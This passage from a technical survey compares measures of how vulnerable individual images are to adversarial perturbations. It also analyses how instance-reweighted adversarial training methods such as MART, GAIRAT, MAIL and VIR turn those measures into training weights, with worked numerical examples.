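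That depends on the path the attack takes. Wang and colleagues give an example in which ordinary PGD had 50 steps to attack one image. The loss almost stopped rising at step 14, the network never made a mistake, and the image received a count of 50, the mark of a very robust input. They then attacked the same image with a better optimiser. It carried some of each step's movement over into the next one (momentum) and searched for the step size that raised the loss most. The loss kept rising after step 14, and the attack succeeded at step 15. (The caption of their plot gives the count as 14.)

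The image was vulnerable, and its count of 50 reflected a failure of the optimiser. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, so the example shows only that the error is possible. Counting the better optimiser's steps instead would not solve the problem. As they note, those steps vary in length, so their number has no clear meaning, and the optimiser can still follow gradients to a poor local maximum.

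Step counts are more useful for comparing networks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records when each correctly classified input first fails during a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1. The ordinary network failed on most inputs after the first step. A network trained against the same budget failed at widely scattered steps, and one trained against a budget of 0.2 withstood the whole attack on many inputs. The counts showed a difference between the adversarially trained networks even though their average losses during the attack looked similar. But many inputs had the same count, at the first step for the weakest network and at the last for the strongest, and the measure cannot distinguish between inputs with the same count. It therefore distinguishes fewer of a network's inputs as adversarial training makes the network more robust.

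### The natural true-class probability

The simplest measure needs no attack. Fakorede and colleagues (2023) call one input more vulnerable than another if the network gives its true class a lower probability on the natural image:

$$p_y(x_1) < p_y(x_2)$$

where $y$ stands for each input's own true label. One forward pass is enough, and the result is continuous and the same whichever attack comes later. The reasoning behind it is that vulnerable images share features with a similar class, as cats do with dogs, and that this makes the network less confident about them.

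Fakorede and colleagues also offer a proof. They start from the model with two Gaussian classes, where the more spread-out class has more natural errors, and conclude that a lower probability of the true class indicates greater vulnerability. However, the proof concerns the share of a whole class that the classifier gets right, while the measure uses the probability that a network assigns to the true class of one image. The proof doesn't connect the two or include an attack, so the support for the measure is empirical.

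The evidence on confidence as a measure of vulnerability depends a lot on the kind of network. On ordinarily trained networks, confidence is a poor guide to which inputs are unusually hard to attack. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for images that took a large perturbation to fool each of four such networks with different architectures. They scored each detection method by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are correctly flagged with the share of the wanted images that the method finds, and has a maximum of 1. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of the network under attack scored 0.030, while a small detector they trained on the internal features of three of the networks scored 0.251.

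For the images that were easy to attack on all four networks, the scores were almost equal, at 0.660 and 0.682. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the boundary, but their results support that conclusion far better for the most robust images than for the most vulnerable ones. They also used the probability of the predicted class, which differs from the true-class probability whenever the network is wrong.

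The output on an unperturbed input is far more informative for robust networks, but it doesn't show how much an attack would change it. Two images with a true-class probability of 0.7 get the same score even if PGD hardly affects one and lowers the other's probability to 0.1. Fakorede and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and combine the probability with a measure of what the attack changes.

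### Probabilistic margins

The true-class probability also leaves out how the network divides the rest among the other classes, so it can rank a misclassified image as safer than a correctly classified one. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the probability of the strongest rival, and they define three versions of this probabilistic margin (PM):

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}} = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

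$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}} = p_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x')$$

$$\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}} = p_y(x) - p_y(x^{(\kappa)})$$

In the last formula, $x^{(\kappa)}$ is the image after the least number of PGD steps. The natural and adversarial margins run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the network classifies the image correctly. A smaller value should mean a more vulnerable input.

Wang and colleagues describe all three as continuous and independent of the attack's path. The natural margin is both. The adversarial margin doesn't depend on the path an attack takes to its final image, but it does depend on which image that is. In the example where PGD stalled, the adversarial margin would be positive for PGD's final image, which the network classified correctly, and negative for the image found by the better optimiser. The adversarial margin is less coarse than the step count, but a weak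 attack can still make an input look less vulnerable than it is.

The third version has more serious problems. It is evaluated at an image chosen by the step count, so it still depends on the attack's path. It can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the attack lowers one image's true-class probability only from 0.99 to 0.97 over all ten steps, which gives a margin of 0.02. Another image starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.45 at the step where the network first misclassifies it, which gives a margin of 0.30. Smaller margins are supposed to mean greater vulnerability, so the first image looks far more vulnerable even though the attack succeeded only on the second. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the other two versions because they thought the third added little to the natural margin.

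The order in which a margin ranks inputs can also depend on whether it uses probabilities or logits. With two classes, both give the same order. With ten classes they may not, because the softmax function spreads probability over every class. Suppose a network gives one image a probability of 0.73 for the true class and 0.27 for a single rival. The probabilistic margin is 0.46 and the logit margin is 1.0. The network gives a second image 0.27 for the true class and about 0.08 for each of the nine others. Its probabilistic margin is 0.19 and its logit margin is 1.2, so the second image is less safe than the first by the probabilistic margin but safer by the logit margin.

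Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities to logits because typical logit sizes can differ between classes, which makes logit margins hard to compare across them. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 with TRADES, weighting inputs by each type of margin. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.60% with probabilistic margins and 49.20% with logit margins. This suggests that probabilistic margins give better weights in that method, but it doesn't show which margin better identifies the inputs closest to the boundary.

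### The increase in loss and the KL divergence

The remaining two measures compare the network's output before and after the attack. The first is the increase in cross-entropy loss,

$$\Delta L = L(x') - L(x) = \log \frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(x')}$$

This measure is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the attack reduces the true-class probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first may change the prediction and the second almost certainly doesn't.

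The second measure is the KL divergence from the natural output to the adversarial one, $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$. TRADES minimises it as part of its loss. Fakorede and colleagues use it only to weight each input's loss, so training doesn't follow its gradient. They argue that an attack removes more useful information from some images than from others, and that the divergence captures this variation.

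The divergence doesn't use the true label, so it can also misjudge an input's vulnerability. Suppose the network gives a cat image probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for frog, and the attack swaps the dog and frog probabilities. The divergence is 0.58, which is large, yet the loss, the margin and the prediction are all unchanged. Maximising cross-entropy doesn't favour such a swap, but the attack in TRADES maximises the divergence itself and might produce one.

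The increase in loss and the divergence are both continuous, and both require the model's outputs on the natural and attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training usually needs one more forward pass to get the natural output, while TRADES already computes both. Errors in the attack affect both measures. If PGD stalls, the measured increase in loss is too small, and usually the divergence is too.

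### Three inputs under every measure

The differences are easiest to see in a two-class classifier. Suppose three inputs have natural margins of 4, 1 and −3, and an attack lowers each margin by 2, as happens in a linear model. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, so each of the first four steps lowers the margin by 0.5 and later steps change nothing. An input with margin $m$ again has a true-class probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

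| Measure | Margin 4, falls to 2 | Margin 1, falls to −1 | Margin −3, falls to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that changes the prediction | 16/255 | 4/255 | 12/255 |
| Least PGD steps, out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Natural true-class probability | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Natural probabilistic margin | 0.96 | 0.46 | −0.91 |
| Adversarial probabilistic margin | 0.76 | −0.46 | −0.99 |
| Difference margin, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{dif}}$ | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
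| Increase in loss | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

(The step count treats a margin of exactly zero as a mistake.)

The attack changes the outcome only for the middle input. The classifier gets the first input right and the last one wrong with or without the attack. The step count, the natural probability, the natural and adversarial margins and the increase in loss all rank the inputs in the same order, with the last as the most vulnerable. The smallest perturbation and the KL divergence rank the middle input as the most vulnerable. The difference margin ranks the first input as more vulnerable than the middle one.

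The two gap measures disagree sharply about the misclassified input. It has by far the largest increase in loss and the smallest divergence. The reason becomes clear when the divergence is written as an average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

Each logarithm is the increase in loss that the attack would cause if $k$ were the true label. The divergence averages these increases over all classes, weighting each by the natural probability of its class. The actual increase in loss is the logarithm for the true label alone.

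For the misclassified input, the attack cuts the true-class probability from 0.047 to 0.007, and the loss rises by 1.96. The divergence weights this increase by the original probability, 0.047, so it contributes only 0.09. The wrong class's probability rises from 0.953 to 0.993, which has a weight of 0.953 and contributes −0.04, for a total divergence of 0.05. The total is small because the classifier already gave the wrong class nearly all of the probability, so its output as a whole hardly changed.

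For the middle input, the true class has a natural probability of 0.73, so most of its loss increase counts in the divergence. With a margin drop of 2, the divergence reaches its maximum of about 0.47 at a natural margin of about 0.65, where the attack moves the input across the boundary. The increase in loss instead keeps growing toward 2 as the natural margin becomes more negative. Reversing the order of the two distributions, as Wang and colleagues do in their version of TRADES, gives divergences of 0.13, 0.46 and 0.03 and does not change the ranking.

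The best measure depends on the purpose. The divergence is better for finding inputs whose classification the attack changes. The increase in loss gives more weight to inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack, some of which may have misleading labels or be impossible to learn. For finding inputs on which the network does badly under attack, the adversarial loss itself is simpler, since it doesn't require subtracting the clean loss.

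As in the earlier linear example, the differences in the table come from how each measure converts margins into a score. One way to avoid this is to keep the margins themselves. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) separates the margin before the attack, the amount the attack removes, and the margin that remains. An evaluation that takes little compute already produces these quantities, and the paper uses them to identify fragility at other budgets. For the three inputs here, the amount removed would be 2 each time, which correctly shows that they differ only in their starting margins.

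### Dependence on the attack, the network and the stage of training

| Measure | Continuous | Uses the true label | Dependence on the attack | Extra work in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | Yes | No | Through errors in the search | Up to thousands of passes |
| Least PGD steps | No | Yes | Through the path | Almost none |
| Natural true-class probability | Yes | Yes | None | One forward pass |
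| Natural probabilistic margin | Yes | Yes | None | One forward pass |
| Adversarial probabilistic margin | Yes | Yes | Through the final image | Almost none |
| Difference margin | Yes | Yes | Through the path | At most one forward pass |
| Increase in loss | Yes | Yes | Through the final image | One forward pass |
| KL divergence | Yes | No | Through the final image | One forward pass |

In Raina and Gales's tests, the ranking of inputs by smallest perturbation changed little with the attack used to estimate it. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, and five other attacks. They compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between FGSM and PGD was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the network. For the three attacks that work very differently from FGSM, including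 the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, it was 0.82 to 0.95. These results look more reassuring than the disagreement Gao and colleagues found between PGD and CW, but the studies differ. Raina and Gales applied one score to all attacks, compared whole rankings and used ordinary networks, so robust networks could still behave differently.

Agreement between attacks also depends on their being allowed similar changes. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a companion study of text classifiers, reports a correlation below 0.2 between two attacks, TextFooler and BAE. It attributes this to the different edits each attack allows, since the smallest successful edit for one may be unavailable to the other. Image attacks usually share a single limit on pixel changes, but an image is still vulnerable only relative to a set of permitted changes.

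All these measures depend on both the input and the network being attacked, so isolating the input's contribution requires experiments with several networks. The results of Raina and Gales imply that mostly the same images are easy to attack on different networks. They tried to detect images that were easy to attack on a fourth architecture but on none of the other three, and the weakest detector achieved an F1 of only 0.006 on CIFAR-10. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about twice the proportion of such images, so they can make up no more than about 0.3% of the test set.

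Random seeds also seem to make little difference, at least to natural confidence. Seguin and colleagues found that the confidence rankings of robust networks changed little between training runs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* cites earlier work that found similar decision boundaries in convolutional networks trained from different seeds. But it also finds that, in ordinary networks, adversarial bugs often need a smaller perturbation than manipulating features does. If such bugs are accidents of one trained network, the smallest perturbation may partly depend on the seed, even when most of the boundary is stable. Measures that depend on the attack's path also vary because PGD often starts at a random point. Fakorede and colleagues name this as a weakness of the step count, but they don't measure how much the counts change.

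The stability of these measures during training is the least studied of these questions. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that the number of hard-to-attack inputs grows during training, so a given step count means something different early and late. It describes the count as uninformative at first and recommends starting with a period of equal weights. Wang and colleagues waited 74 epochs (passes through the training set) before using their margins, and Fakorede and colleagues waited 75, out of 115. These delays are a sensible precaution, but neither group reports how strongly an input's rank in one epoch predicts its rank in the next. Averaging an input's difficulty over many epochs would reduce the noise, but the average would partly reflect earlier versions of the network.

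### How far the rankings agree

Ngnawé and colleagues made the only really thorough comparison between two of these kinds of measure, FAB distance and the natural logit margin. Their margin is close to the natural probabilistic margin but uses logits and ignores the true label. Kendall's correlation between the two measures was 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, and 0.74 to 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 networks. The correlation did not depend on how robust the network was.

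They also proved that a single threshold on the logit margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs at every budget only if the logit margin and the distance put all inputs in the same order. Real networks do not meet this condition. For the 17 networks with strong correlations, a threshold that flagged 95% of the inputs vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged between 13% and 33% of the robust ones. For the two exceptions, it flagged about 83% of the robust inputs, which makes the margin almost useless for separating the two groups.

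The problem in those two networks lies partly in the last layer, because the features that feed the logits contain information about distance that the logit margin lacks. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network on 5,000 training images to use these features to predict the distance, which raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. In one of the two networks, the original correlation also varied considerably between classes, so using its margins to compare cats with ships could be misleading.

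Researchers have studied the step count less carefully. Wang and colleagues grouped training images by step count and plotted the natural probabilistic margins in each group. The margins overlapped widely between groups, with many outliers, and images with counts of 7 and 9 had almost the same typical margin. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the count is unstable. It could also mean that the count reflects some effect of the attack that the natural margin doesn't, and the plot alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

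Nayak and colleagues compared the step count with distance on a ResNet-18, using both PGD and DeepFool. They describe the correlation as low but give no coefficient. Images at similar distances needed quite different numbers of steps, which they attribute to the attack's curved path. They treat the step count as the standard, so they conclude that distance is an unreliable measure of vulnerability. Distance seems the better standard for an attacker with a fixed budget and plenty of time, who succeeds if a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, however many steps it takes to find. The step count matters more when each step takes a lot of time or computation.

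No study appears to rank the same inputs by all six kinds of measure, or to report a rank correlation between distance and either the increase in loss or the KL divergence. Such a study would not be hard to run, because a single graphics card is enough to compute FAB distances for 10,000 test images, and the other scores require little more than a PGD attack on the same images. Comparing inputs with equal natural margins would be most informative, because only that comparison could show whether a gap measure adds information beyond what a single forward pass provides.

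## Turning a vulnerability measure into training weights

Researchers have built training weights on these measures without such a comparison. Weighted adversarial training changes the usual objective in one place, by multiplying each image's loss by a weight $w_i$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

A weight function turns each input's vulnerability measure into a training weight $w_i$. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. The four best-known schemes, MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR, all give more weight to inputs that look more vulnerable, but the amount of extra weight varies greatly between them.

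### The training loop

For each batch of images, a weighted method takes five steps:

1. Run PGD against the current network, with its parameters fixed, to turn each natural image $x_i$ into an attacked image $x_i'$.
2. Compute the vulnerability measure from the natural image, the attacked image or the path of the attack.
3. Apply the weight function, and rescale the weights if the method calls for it.
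4. Treat the weights as constants and compute the gradient of the weighted loss.
5. Update the parameters, discard the weights and move on to the next batch.

An image's weight doesn't depend on its earlier weights, so an image that gets almost no weight in one epoch can get a large one in the next if the network now performs worse on it.

Step 4 matters because the weights depend on the network's parameters too. By the product rule,

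$$\nabla_\theta (w_i L_i) = w_i \nabla_\theta L_i + L_i \nabla_\theta w_i$$

and treating the weight as a constant drops the last term. Without this step, training could lower the objective by changing the weights instead of improving the predictions. Suppose two images have losses of 2 and 0.1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so that the weighted average loss is 1.81. If the network becomes less sure of the easy image, its loss might rise to 0.3 and its weight to 0.3. The weighted average then falls to about 1.58, although one image has got worse and the other has not improved.

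GAIRAT's weight depends on a whole number of attack steps, which has no useful gradient, so training doesn't optimise the weight. With a continuous measure, the programmer has to block the gradient through the weight explicitly. MART doesn't block it, so its weight is optimised along with the rest of the loss.

### The burn-in period

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR all begin with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1, because their vulnerability measures are not yet informative. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who proposed MAIL, add that wrong weights could mislead training and that the errors could accumulate.

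The length of the burn-in follows the learning-rate schedule. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which introduced GAIRAT, uses a burn-in of 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for a wide network in its main experiments. Both end when the learning rate first drops to a tenth of its initial value. The burn-ins of MAIL (74 epochs) and VIR (75 epochs) also end at the first drop. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training is most robust soon after this drop, so the weights take effect at about the time an unweighted run peaks. In GAIRAT's wide-network experiments, the unweighted runs did best under PGD-20 at epoch 60 or 61, and the GAIRAT runs at epoch 90 or 92.

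Besides guarding against bad early measurements, the burn-in therefore confines the weights to the late phase of training, when robust overfitting sets in. Its length also sets the strength of the method. With a shorter burn-in, GAIRAT gained more accuracy under PGD-20 but lost a little natural accuracy. With a longer one, it gained less accuracy under PGD-20 but lost no natural accuracy.

MART applies its weights from the start of training. This does little harm because an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability near 0.1, so the weights all start near 0.9.

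### MART and misclassified inputs

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) came out of an experiment in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind MAIL. They trained an eight-layer network adversarially until it classified 87% of the natural training images correctly. They then selected the 13% it got wrong and an equal number it got right, and retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently from the rest of the data.

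Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during training drastically lowered robustness under PGD-20, while doing the same to the correctly classified images lowered it only slightly. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but using it on the correctly classified ones lowered robustness somewhat. Adding a KL penalty like the one in TRADES helped with both sets, especially the misclassified images.

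Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that the loss on misclassified images matters more than the strength of the attack on them. Their reasoning is that the network may find it too hard to classify such an image correctly under attack when it cannot do so without one, but it can still learn to keep its output stable. The loss for one image is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + c\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

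The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. Only the KL penalty has a per-image weight, $1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class on the natural image. The coefficient $c$, usually 5 or 6, is the same for every image.

The derivation started from a yes-or-no condition that applied the penalty only to misclassified images. Training cannot optimise such a condition directly, so the derivation replaced it with the probability, which changes smoothly. The gradient through the weight has the useful side effect of raising the true-class probability on the natural image, most strongly where the attack changes the output most. The weight is the only part of the loss that applies the true label to the natural image.

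These weights are mild. An image with a natural probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95 and one at 0.9 gets 0.1, a ratio of less than ten, and the unweighted terms keep both images in training. The experiment behind them is suggestive, but it compares two groups and gives little evidence of how weights should vary within each. Removing the factor $1-p_y(x)$ lowered robustness under PGD-20 throughout training, but it also increased the penalty on every image, so the test does not isolate the effect of unequal weighting.

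### GAIRAT and limited model capacity

GAIRAT puts its weight on the adversarial loss itself. The weight depends on $\kappa$, the least number of PGD steps that cause a misclassification, out of a maximum of $K$:

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $\kappa$ increases. The constant $\lambda$ shifts this drop, and for $K = 10$ the weight is one half at $\kappa = 5 + \lambda$. An infinitely large $\lambda$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

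*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes the choice of function as heuristic and the best one as an open question. (Later methods have tried to find weights by optimisation instead.) It also tries a linear function, $1-\kappa/(K+1)$, and a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, applied to the same expression that goes into the tanh. With $\lambda = -1$ and $K = 10$, the weights before any rescaling are as follows:

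| Steps, $\kappa$ | Tanh | Sigmoid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The tanh and the sigmoid are the same curve, since $(1+\tanh z)/2 = \sigma(2z)$, but the tanh version is twice as steep. Beyond five steps, each further step divides the tanh weight by about 7.4. In this comparison, the tanh version had the best accuracy under PGD-20 and lost about as much natural accuracy as the others, so steeper weights did better against that attack.

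The argument for such unequal weights is that networks have limited capacity. Networks that can fit all their natural training images do not come close to fitting the attacked ones. After 100 epochs of adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget, none of the networks tested had reached zero error on them. Greatly increasing the number of parameters lowered that error only by a small factor, and a larger budget raised it considerably.

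The paper's explanation is that the network has to keep its output stable over the whole neighbourhood of each image. The paper puts the size of this neighbourhood at $(1+\varepsilon)^d$ for an image with $d$ colour values, or about $10^{41}$ for CIFAR-10. If capacity is scarce, it should go to the images near the decision boundary, because these determine where the boundary runs. The paper compares them to the support vectors of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it.

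The size of the neighbourhood is doubtful evidence, because a linear classifier can be stable over the same neighbourhood without any extra parameters if the image's margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The training errors are better evidence, although 100 epochs may be too few to tell whether a model lacks capacity or needs more training. GAIRAT also ended with a higher error than unweighted training on attacked training images, but a lower error on test images under PGD-20, which looks more like reduced overfitting than better use of capacity.

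The paper also claims that weighting reduces overfitting. When the learning rate drops, the number of images that withstand the attack rises sharply. The paper argues that these images then dominate the updates, so training keeps reinforcing what the network has already learned and puts too little weight on the images it gets wrong. However, the capacity argument remains the standard explanation, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) gives it as the reason for both GAIRAT and MAIL.

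### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already gives little influence to images that the network classifies confidently, so it is unclear why they also need a small weight.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* accepts that the loss distinguishes important images from unimportant ones in ordinary training, but argues that it does so less well in adversarial training. The attack searches for the image with the highest loss, and the network learns to eliminate such images, so the losses become less useful for judging importance. The paper calls this the blocking effect and presents explicit weights based on step counts to get around it.

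It does not measure the effect, but the premise is plausible. Seguin and colleagues found that the logit gaps of robust networks cluster near zero, which would shrink the differences in loss. Suppose one attacked image keeps a true-class probability of 0.55 and is still classified correctly, while another falls to 0.45 and is misclassified. The derivatives of their losses with respect to the true class's logit have magnitudes of 0.45 and 0.55, so the two images have nearly the same influence on the update.

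If the first image withstands all ten steps and the second has a step count of 6, their GAIRAT weights differ by a factor of about 2,900. But both images are very close to the boundary, and it is hard to see why one should matter thousands of times more than the other. The blocking effect may justify some explicit weighting, but not differences this large.

### MAIL and the probabilistic margin

MAIL, or margin-aware instance reweighting learning, replaces the step count with a probabilistic margin, usually the adversarial one, $\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{adv}}$. The weight function is a sigmoid:

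$$w = \sigma\big(-s\,(\mathrm{PM} - b)\big)$$

The slope $s$ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and $b$ is the margin at which the weight is one half. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the function as a softened way of selecting images. They divide images into three groups by margin. Images with large positive margins are safe and need little attention, those with small positive margins are easy to attack and need more, and those with negative margins need the most because the attack has already succeeded.

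The values of $s$ and $b$ depend on the loss being weighted. MAIL-AT, which weights the ordinary adversarial training loss, uses $s = 10$ and $b = -0.5$. MAIL-TRADES, which weights the KL penalty in TRADES, uses $s = 2$ and $b = 0$.

| Probabilistic margin | MAIL-AT weight | MAIL-TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
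| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.12 |

The MAIL-AT weights fit the stated rationale poorly. The aim is to emphasise images close to the decision boundary, but an attacked image exactly on the boundary gets only about 1/150 of the weight of one that the network misclassifies with complete confidence. In effect, MAIL-AT trains on images that are confidently misclassified under attack and almost ignores those that are still narrowly classified correctly. MAIL-TRADES varies its weights far less, with the largest about 7 times the smallest. A continuous measure is finer than the step count, but the slope of the weighting function still determines how many images contribute substantially to training.

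### VIR and the floor

VIR, or vulnerability-aware instance reweighting, multiplies two measures and adds a constant:

$$w = \alpha\,e^{-\gamma\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \beta$$

Fakorede and colleagues multiply the exponential by the KL divergence so that an image gets a large weight only if both are large. They also include a floor $\beta$ (unrelated to the coefficient in TRADES), because the product alone could give the less vulnerable images almost no influence on training.

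For ordinary adversarial training (VIR-AT) they chose $\alpha = 7$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.007$ by trial. An image with a natural true-class probability of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.3 then gets

$$7 \times e^{-2} \times 0.3 + 0.007 \approx 0.29$$

and an image with a probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1 gets

$$7 \times e^{-9} \times 0.1 + 0.007 \approx 0.007$$

In the second case the product is only about 0.00009, and nearly all of the weight comes from the floor.

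With $\gamma = 10$, the exponential varies by a factor of about 22,000 as the probability goes from 0 to 1. The divergence varies much less, so it rarely changes which of two images gets the larger weight when they differ clearly in confidence. VIR-AT is therefore closer to a confidence-based weight with a correction for the attack than to an even combination of the two factors.

### The three inputs again

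In the two-class example, the attack changes the outcome only for the middle of the three inputs. Each input's influence on the update is its weight times $1-p_y(x')$, the size of the derivative with respect to the true class's logit. The table shows each input's share of the total influence.

| Weighting | Margin 4, falls to 2 | Margin 1, falls to −1 | Margin −3, falls to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 40% | 54% |
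| GAIRAT ($\lambda = -1$) | Under 0.001% | 42% | 58% |
| MAIL-AT | Under 0.001% | 23% | 77% |
| VIR-AT | 0.3% | 3% | 97% |

Even without weights, the safe input has only a small share. GAIRAT removes that share almost entirely and leaves the balance between the other two inputs about the same. MAIL-AT also moves influence towards the input that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. VIR-AT moves much more influence to this misclassified input. The middle input's divergence is nearly nine times as large, but the exponential favours the misclassified input by a factor of more than 900.

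The example probably exaggerates the problem for VIR. With ten classes, a robust network often gives the correct class a probability of only 0.3 or 0.4 even when it classifies the image correctly, and such images get a substantial weight. But all three methods give a misclassified input at least as much weight as an otherwise similar one near the boundary. GAIRAT's objective does not require this, since it requires weights to fall with distance from the boundary only for correctly classified images. The paper notes that misclassified images far from the boundary might be outliers worth discarding, but it does not pursue that possibility and gives all misclassified images large weights.

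### How steep functions remove well-protected inputs

The effect on a whole batch is larger than the effect on three inputs suggests, because a robust network may protect most of its training images. Suppose that 20% of a batch has a count of 0 under GAIRAT and the other 80% withstands all ten steps. That 80% gets about 0.002% of the total weight with the tanh function, 1% with the sigmoid and 27% with the linear function. With tanh, the update from a batch of 128 images is effectively an average over about 26 of them, which makes it noisier.

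Some of the images that lose their weight are vulnerable despite having a count of 10. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) raises a similar concern about methods that reduce computation by attacking only part of each batch. An image with a low loss or a large margin can look safe by a score computed at a single point, so the method leaves it out of adversarial training. That paper instead selects images by how much the output changes under harmless alterations that preserve the label.

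Even an image that is truly safe may need some training to stay safe. The weights come from the current network, so a neglected image regains its weight only after it has become vulnerable. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT and MAIL do well under PGD but poorly under stronger attacks because they neglect less vulnerable images.

VIR's floor of 0.007 makes a difference despite its small size. In a batch where 20% of the images have a probability of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.3, and the other 80% have a probability of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1, the floor raises the well-protected images' share of the total weight from 0.1% to 9%. When Fakorede and colleagues removed the floor, accuracy rose slightly under PGD-100 and fell by almost a point under AutoAttack, which is consistent with their explanation.

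Steep weights can also make training collapse onto the easiest images. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), the weights fall exponentially for harder images, and a practical shortcut that left out a balancing factor would have driven the weights of hard images to nearly zero. The paper avoids this by multiplying the exponent by a factor such as 0.001. A difference of 5 in the underlying score then changes the weight by only 0.5%, so the weights are almost equal.

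### Normalisation and the learning rate

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged but makes the whole update larger or smaller, exactly as a change in the learning rate would. GAIRAT and MAIL prevent this by requiring the weights to average 1. For a batch of $m$ images, the normalised weight is

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{m\,w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j}$$

In the GAIRAT batch with 20% vulnerable images, each vulnerable image gets a normalised weight of about 5. If the network improves and only 10% remain vulnerable, each gets about 10. An image's weight therefore depends on the other images in its batch, and as training succeeds, each remaining vulnerable image gains influence, including any with wrong labels.

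Fakorede and colleagues' published algorithm for VIR-AT has no such step. In the batch above, the average VIR-AT weight is 0.064. When the weights replace the burn-in value of 1, the gradient shrinks as if the learning rate were cut to about a sixteenth (ignoring that unequal weights also change the gradient's direction). The schedule cuts the actual learning rate to a tenth at almost the same epoch, so the combined reduction would be about 160-fold.

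Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero to limit overfitting, does not shrink when the training weights shrink the loss, so it becomes about sixteen times as strong relative to the loss. The smaller loss and the relatively stronger weight decay could both affect robust overfitting, and neither depends on which images are vulnerable. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, a fair baseline would be an unweighted run with its loss reduced by the same factor, but the paper does not include one.

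With TRADES, the scale of the weights changes the balance between the two terms of the loss. VIR-TRADES multiplies only the KL penalty by the weight, with $\alpha = 8$, $\gamma = 3$ and a floor of 1.6. The same two kinds of image get weights of 2.9 and 1.65, so the weighting is mild. But the penalty already has a coefficient of 5, so the floor makes the effective coefficient at least 8 for every image. The unweighted TRADES networks in the comparison used 4 for ResNet-18 and 6 for the wide network. Zhang and colleagues showed that a larger coefficient by itself tends to raise robustness and lower natural accuracy.

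Fakorede and colleagues also tested TRADES with the divergence alone as the weight. Natural accuracy rose by three points, and accuracy under PGD-100 fell by more than two. The divergence is usually well below 1, so this weight mostly shrinks the penalty. Using a smaller coefficient without weighting should have a similar effect.

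## Whether weighted training keeps average robustness under strong attacks

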